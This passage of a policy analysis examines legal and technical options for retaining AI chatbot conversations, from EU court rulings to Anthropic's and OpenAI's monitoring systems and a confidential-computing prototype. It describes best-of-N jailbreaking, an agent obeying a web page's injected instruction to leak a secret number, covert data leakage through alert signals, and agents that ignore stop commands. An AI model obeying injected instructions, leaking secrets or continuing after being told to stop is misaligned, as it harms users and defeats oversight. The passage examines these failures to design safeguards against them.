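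A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep metadata for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck it down because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime. The directive also lacked adequate rules on access and security, and it gave no objective criteria for choosing the retention period.

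Some governments kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court held that member states could not require general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, but could require targeted retention to fight serious crime. A court or independent body would normally have to approve access to the data.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) set out exceptions that let states require general retention of traffic and location data for a limited time if they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. To fight serious crime, states may require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited period, or order them to freeze existing data quickly. The Court also applied the GDPR to hosting companies and rejected general retention by them, so AI providers cannot assume that these limits protect only telephone customers.

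A short storage period does not make a blanket retention rule lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required storing traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. In 2024 it allowed wider use of IP addresses, even against ordinary offences such as online copyright infringement, but only if the data are kept strictly separate so that officials cannot draw precise conclusions about people's private lives.

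All these cases concerned metadata. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found that the directive did not violate the "essence" of the right to privacy because it did not let authorities learn the content of communications. A year later, in *Schrems*, it held that a law giving authorities generalised access to content does violate that essence. *Schrems* does not settle whether an archive that police can open only with an individual warrant would be lawful, because that is not generalised access. But a duty to keep everyone's chats would intrude further on privacy than the metadata laws that failed, and would very probably fail too.

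This creates a problem for the combined rule in the previous section, which would keep all content for a short period and flagged content for longer. In the EU, keeping everyone's content, even briefly, is the weakest part of that rule. A drafter would do better to require general retention only for account identities and IP addresses, and to preserve an account's content once objective evidence links it to serious crime. Quick freezing orders could cover other cases, though they cannot recover chats already deleted.

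New legislation may test these limits. In June 2025, the European Commission announced an impact assessment on new EU retention rules, as part of a plan to improve police access to data. Germany's governing parties agreed that year to seek three months' storage of IP addresses, a narrower duty than the one the Court rejected. Neither plan includes a duty to keep chatbot conversations.

### What happens to stored chats

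A retention law can limit police access, but other people may also want the archive. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The order applied even where privacy laws might require deletion.

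The preservation order covered ChatGPT's free and paid consumer accounts, its Team plan, and API customers without zero data retention. The Enterprise and Edu versions were exempt. The court ended the general duty to preserve new logs from 26 September 2025, but the logs already saved remained available for the lawsuit. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations from its existing logs, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Neither the preservation order nor the disclosure was related to suspected misuse by users.

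Individual conversations also become evidence. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that an August 2026 Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much evidence never becomes public. In one case, lawyers for social media companies obtained the chat history of a teenager who had sued the companies over his mental health. He had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the chat history did not affect the outcome.

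The Post's review also includes a case where chats helped protect someone. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida user, Darren Zhou, who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Police found that he had sent her anonymous messages, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. Police often find conversations on a suspect's phone, so not all such evidence depends on a provider's archive. OpenAI disclosed data from just over 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, a small number, though more than four times the total a year earlier.

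When a company fails, its creditors may want to sell its archive. In November 2026, an *AI Weekly* item from the Electronic Privacy Information Center reported that chat logs of 20 million users of Character.AI, a service offering conversations with artificial characters, had entered a bankruptcy sale. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the centre, described bankruptcy as a way for companies to escape their privacy obligations. US bankruptcy law does restrict the sale of personal information if the company's privacy policy forbids it, but many policies expressly allow a transfer to a buyer. *Chatrie* may not help either. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the ruling did not address whether the government can simply buy revealing data.

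Careless storage can expose an archive without any sale or lawsuit. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz did not show that criminals had copied the data. The logs went back only about three weeks, to 6 January, so a 30-day deletion rule would not have prevented their exposure.

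### Proposals to cap retention

Some US proposals would instead set a maximum period for keeping chats. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July draft from Representative Valerie Foushee, would forbid chatbot providers from keeping logs for more than five years. It adapts a model bill with a ten-year limit, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote for three advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

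Both caps allow longer storage where another law requires it, so a retention duty could coexist with them. A six-month retention period would also be shorter than either cap. But the federal draft's separate right to deletion has no such exception, so it would conflict with a retention duty. If Congress passed both laws, it would have to say whether users could delete a chat during the compulsory period.

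The federal draft would also forbid the sale of chat logs and let injured users sue. The sale ban could have blocked a separate sale of Character.AI's logs, although a buyer might still acquire the whole company. Officials would need a warrant under the wiretap statute, which is harder to get than a normal search warrant because they must generally show that ordinary investigative methods have failed or would probably fail. The draft does not clearly stop private litigants from seeking chats.

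The privacy groups want such limits because, they argue, people confide in chatbots and companies have commercial reasons to exploit what they learn. The model bill would therefore ban using chat logs for advertising. In its case for warrants, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds that weak privacy would discourage people from using AI to learn or seek help. A retention duty could have that effect even if police never opened most of the records.

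The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, focuses on the choices companies make before any government demands data. Abdalla reports that participants saw trade-offs between keeping data for safety and minimising it for privacy. Much of what governments can obtain depends on what data companies keep and whether they can link it to a user. Google, for example, moved location histories onto users' phones in 2025 and then said it could no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. A duty to keep content could prevent AI providers from making a similar change.

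### Which safeguards would have helped

The archives in these cases existed without a retention duty, so safeguards attached only to such a duty would have changed little. A more useful question is what de Mello Barreto's suggested protections would have done if they had covered everything the companies stored.

| Safeguard | What it could have prevented | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
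| Narrow categories of record | Storage of most innocent chats, including the teenager's | Exposure of the dangerous chats that remained |
| Legal process for government access | Informal handovers to police | The preservation order, civil lawsuits, the bankruptcy sale and the DeepSeek exposure |
| Fixed deletion | The sale of old conversations | The exposure of recent logs at DeepSeek |
| Limits on police use | Use of the archive for lesser offences | Civil lawsuits, sales and breaches |
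| Independent oversight | Perhaps the DeepSeek exposure, if the overseer tested security | Valid court orders and a lawful bankruptcy sale |
| A right to sue | Some careless handling, by making it expensive | Disclosure under a valid court order |

Some of these protections would also have drawbacks. A limit to catastrophic misuse would exclude threats against one person, so it could have removed Zhou's conversations as well as the teenager's. A right to sue would do little for users of a bankrupt company, because they may have to wait for payment alongside its other creditors.

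A rule requiring deletion after a fixed period needs particularly careful wording. De Mello Barreto would let only a warrant extend the period, which would rule out an extension through a preservation order like the one in the New York Times case. But a general duty to delete might not have stopped that order, since the judge had already considered privacy laws. To protect deleted chats from civil lawsuits, Congress would have to state that courts cannot extend storage for such cases, and accept that some litigants would lose evidence they need.

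The list does not cover bankruptcy or security, so a drafter would need to add rules for both. If a provider goes bankrupt, the law could require it to destroy chats that aren't needed for an investigation and transfer the rest to a supervised custodian, instead of selling them. Encrypting the logs could limit what an intruder can read, as long as the keys are stored elsewhere.

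## Keeping records that the provider's staff cannot read

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers who wanted its most capable models to accept a 30-day archive, including those who had zero data retention (ZDR). No law required this, but the policy is a useful trial of compulsory retention because it shows how customers react when they can't refuse an archive. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced systems in which software checks stored conversations that the provider's staff cannot read.

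### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June with two new models, Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, consumers and most businesses noticed no change because the company already stored their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention to use the new models but could keep ZDR for older ones.

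The rule applies wherever a customer uses the models, including through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the stored data stays with the cloud company. A law could likewise require records for a model wherever it is used, but it would have to specify which company answers a warrant.

Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

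By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A court order could therefore extend storage, as happened to OpenAI in the New York Times case. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the period as "at least 30 days", so the 30 days are a minimum, like a legal retention period.

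### How customers responded

Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the new models difficult to use under this rule. A company that lets another vendor hold its data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be allowed to see them.

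The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Its private questions are useful only while they stay secret, so it requires zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with every provider it tests. Nobody suspected the foundation of misuse, but it objected to a copy of its questions being kept outside its control.

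A company that imposes such a rule alone risks losing customers to competitors. On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system that would let it keep offering ZDR. The next day Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the required data themselves, as Popular AI (2026) recounts in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*. Anthropic confirmed the change on 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, and offered eligible customers ZDR in the meantime.

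This sequence gives some support to a uniform legal duty, because if every comparable provider had to keep records, none could win customers by keeping fewer. But that duty would solve only the competitive problem. A law firm that may not show client files to outsiders would face the same conflict with every provider, and the ARC Prize Foundation would have nowhere to run its tests. Customers could also turn to foreign providers or run models on their own machines.

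The trial also doesn't show how much retention helps. Anthropic reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the summer but did not say how many cases the stored conversations helped it find. If a law requiring providers to hold the records themselves had passed in June, it might have ruled out the alternatives that appeared in August and September. A drafter could instead require that records be kept for a set period and that investigators can obtain them, leaving some choice over where they are stored.

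### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI described Private Safety Processing (PSP) in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It works in five steps:

1. The model answers a request, and OpenAI's existing safety software checks that exchange by itself.
2. The conversation goes into storage. Under "ZDR with PSP", the customer controls the storage. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the conversation in encrypted form.
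3. Software reads related conversations together and looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards or an agent that keeps working after someone has told it to stop.
4. When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI sees only its category and severity.
5. The customer's staff investigate using their own records. OpenAI can act against the account on the basis of the signal, and a customer who wants to appeal or help with an investigation may choose to share the text.

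The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT accounts, for which ZDR was never available, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes.

An outside investigator could get account information and a record of the alert from OpenAI, but would usually have to ask the customer for the conversation. Under Private Retention, OpenAI does store the text, but the company said in August that customers would hold the keys and its staff would have no copy. A court could then order OpenAI to hand over the files and receive text that nobody can read without the customer's help. The archive may also be incomplete, because OpenAI's developer documentation from November refers to keeping flagged content and "a sample of requests".

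Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that this leaves the provider with the alert and the customer with the case. Gogia considers PSP a way of detecting abuse and says it does not give a business a forensic record, so a business that wants one has to build it.

Even short signals can reveal something about the conversations behind them. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that PSP limits what each review discloses, but that the total over many reviews remains an open problem. If each review produces a signal with 16 possible values, or four bits, a thousand reviews could disclose up to 4,000 bits, enough for about 500 characters of text. Ordinary alerts would reveal far less, but someone who tampered with the reviewing software could use them to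 smuggle text out. Limiting the size of each signal therefore works better when the number of signals is also limited.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), lets customers store their conversations in their own accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, use their own encryption keys and decide who has access. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.

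Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do next, and Anthropic's employees don't have to review anything. The announcement does not describe a separate signal to Anthropic like the category and severity that OpenAI receives, so it is unclear what an investigator could learn from Anthropic beyond account information.

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so the evidence available to investigators could differ greatly between businesses with EFS. If a business uses its own keys but lets Anthropic's staff review flags, those staff may have read a suspicious conversation and be able to describe it. If it uses all three options, investigators would have to get the conversation from the business. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and for moving the data.

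Eight members of an association of bank security chiefs helped Anthropic design EFS. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the association's president on the need to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look. A law that permits customer-held storage should specify the same things. It should also set the retention period, because published descriptions of EFS differ on this point. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, whereas *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says the 30-day requirement moves to the customer's storage.

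Both systems were only partly established by December 2026. OpenAI published a technical white paper on PSP on 22 September, and its November documentation lists both versions. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic was still introducing EFS in phases and offering eligible customers temporary ZDR, which by then also covered the newer Fable 5.2.

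The temporary arrangement covers a customer's internal business applications, and some companies that build products on Claude can extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for example after misuse. Anthropic's software still checks requests as they arrive, but the company keeps no archive to search later. Investigators may find less evidence about these customers at Anthropic than the June rule would have preserved.

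### Three cases of misuse

If a business uses PSP or EFS and controls both the storage and the keys, how useful the records are depends on who commits the misuse.

| Case | Who holds the conversations | Could that party delete them? | What a copy held by the provider would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee misuses the account | The employer | Yes | A record that neither the employee nor the employer can erase |
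| A thief uses stolen credentials | The victim | Yes, but it has little reason to | A way to compare activity across several victims |
| The customer is the wrongdoer | The suspect | Yes, or it can destroy the keys | Often the only readable copy |

Customer-held storage works best in the first case. If a bank employee uses the bank's account to plan a fraud, the alert goes to a security team that can read the conversation and match it to a login. The employee should have no control over the storage, so the people who run it need supervision too. The bank might also prefer to let embarrassing records expire, though the Justice Department's memo gives American companies a reason to keep them.

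When a thief uses a stolen API key, the requests are saved in the storage of the key's owner. If the key only allows its holder to send requests, the thief would have to steal more than the key to erase them. But thieves often use several keys. Anthropic's threat report describes an activist who spent a month attacking organisations through stolen keys. Each key's owner would have held only part of the record of that campaign. Investigators would have to find every owner and combine the records, while the provider's staff could compare only account data and any alerts they received.

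If the customer is the wrongdoer, the alert warns them, and they can then delete the conversations, destroy the keys or move to another provider. OpenAI might ban the account after seeing the category and severity, but it would have little to show the police. A subpoena to the customer would warn them again. Investigators might do better to ask the cloud company to preserve a copy secretly, though that copy may be unreadable without the keys.

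The platform behind the chikungunya grant application already used zero data retention (ZDR) to hide conversations. If customers had stored the records themselves, the platform's operator would also have received the alerts about its own users.

A law could make deletion harder by requiring customers to use storage that prevents files from being erased before a set date. The large cloud companies already sell such storage. The provider could also keep a hash of each exchange, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one character changes the hash. An investigator who later received the customer's log could recalculate the hashes and compare them with the provider's to see whether anything was missing or different. The calculation should include a random value stored with the text, because otherwise someone could identify a short prompt by hashing likely guesses.

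Fingerprints can show that a record was deleted, but they can't restore its text. A customer planning a serious crime might delete the records and accept a fine rather than hand over proof. For the most dangerous uses, the law would therefore have to require a copy that the customer can't control, perhaps with an independent custodian that releases the decryption key only under a warrant.

### Questioning saved conversations inside protected hardware

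In PSP and EFS, software must be able to read the conversations even if the provider's employees cannot, so customers have to trust that the software reveals no more than the provider promises. Confidential computing can reduce the need for that trust by running the program in a protected environment on the processor, where the machine's owner cannot read the program's memory. Before sending data, a user can check a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software inside, a procedure called remote attestation. In 2025, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* set out design principles for running AI models this way.

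Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany built a prototype called CORDE that also records what leaves the protected environment. Before the system sends any information from a user's conversation to the provider or anyone else, it must write the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a ledger that the user can inspect. If the ledger can't store the entry, the system sends nothing. Each user's entries are numbered consecutively, so a gap shows that one is missing. Users can also check that the system writes to the same ledger the provider shows them, which stops the provider from keeping a second, hidden one.

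The prototype keeps conversations encrypted in ordinary storage and decrypts them only inside approved software running in protected hardware. The researchers used invented data to demonstrate how an investigation could work:

1. A user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and told it not to share the number. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address and not mention it, and the agent obeyed.
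2. The user found the outgoing request in the ledger and sent the provider a summary with the number removed.
3. The provider put a written question to a second AI agent inside the protected environment. That agent read the saved conversation and wrote a short report.
4. The system recorded the report in the ledger and then sent it to the provider.

The report correctly traced the instruction to the web page and left out the secret number. It called the failure a "policy violation" rather than prompt injection, the usual name for an attack through hidden instructions. The researchers treated the model's reliability as outside the demonstration's scope, so one successful report is little evidence of how often such an investigator would miss something or reveal too much. A criminal could also plant instructions for the investigating agent in a conversation. The prototype's agent has instructions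 to treat saved messages as evidence, but the café example shows that models don't always follow such warnings.

In performance tests on 723 tasks from AppWorld, where agents use simulated online services, recording disclosures in the ledger raised the average time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. The agent completed only 13.28% of the tasks with or without the ledger, a low rate that the researchers attribute to the model and its setup. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched entries in the ledger. When the researchers deliberately made ledger entries fail, the system held back the corresponding messages. Keeping a complete record of disclosures therefore seems to add little delay, at least for slow tasks like these.

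CORDE's users must still place considerable trust in the chip makers and in whoever reviews the software. The design doesn't defend against attacks that infer secrets from timing or other physical traces, and each software update needs a fresh review. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges of such systems.

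CORDE doesn't guarantee that the records will survive, which is its most serious gap for a retention law. The provider can delete the encrypted files or shut down the ledger. Users would see an error, but the conversations might be gone. A law would have to require backup copies of both the files and the keys. The prototype also examines one user at a time, so it could not connect dozens of accounts used by the same operation.

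The ledger would also alert suspects, because users can see every disclosure of their own data. This protects them from secret searches by the provider, but it would reveal a police request as soon as the system released the data. Using the design in criminal cases would require a law letting courts delay that notice for a limited time, and software that could hide an entry until the delay ends without letting the provider hide others.
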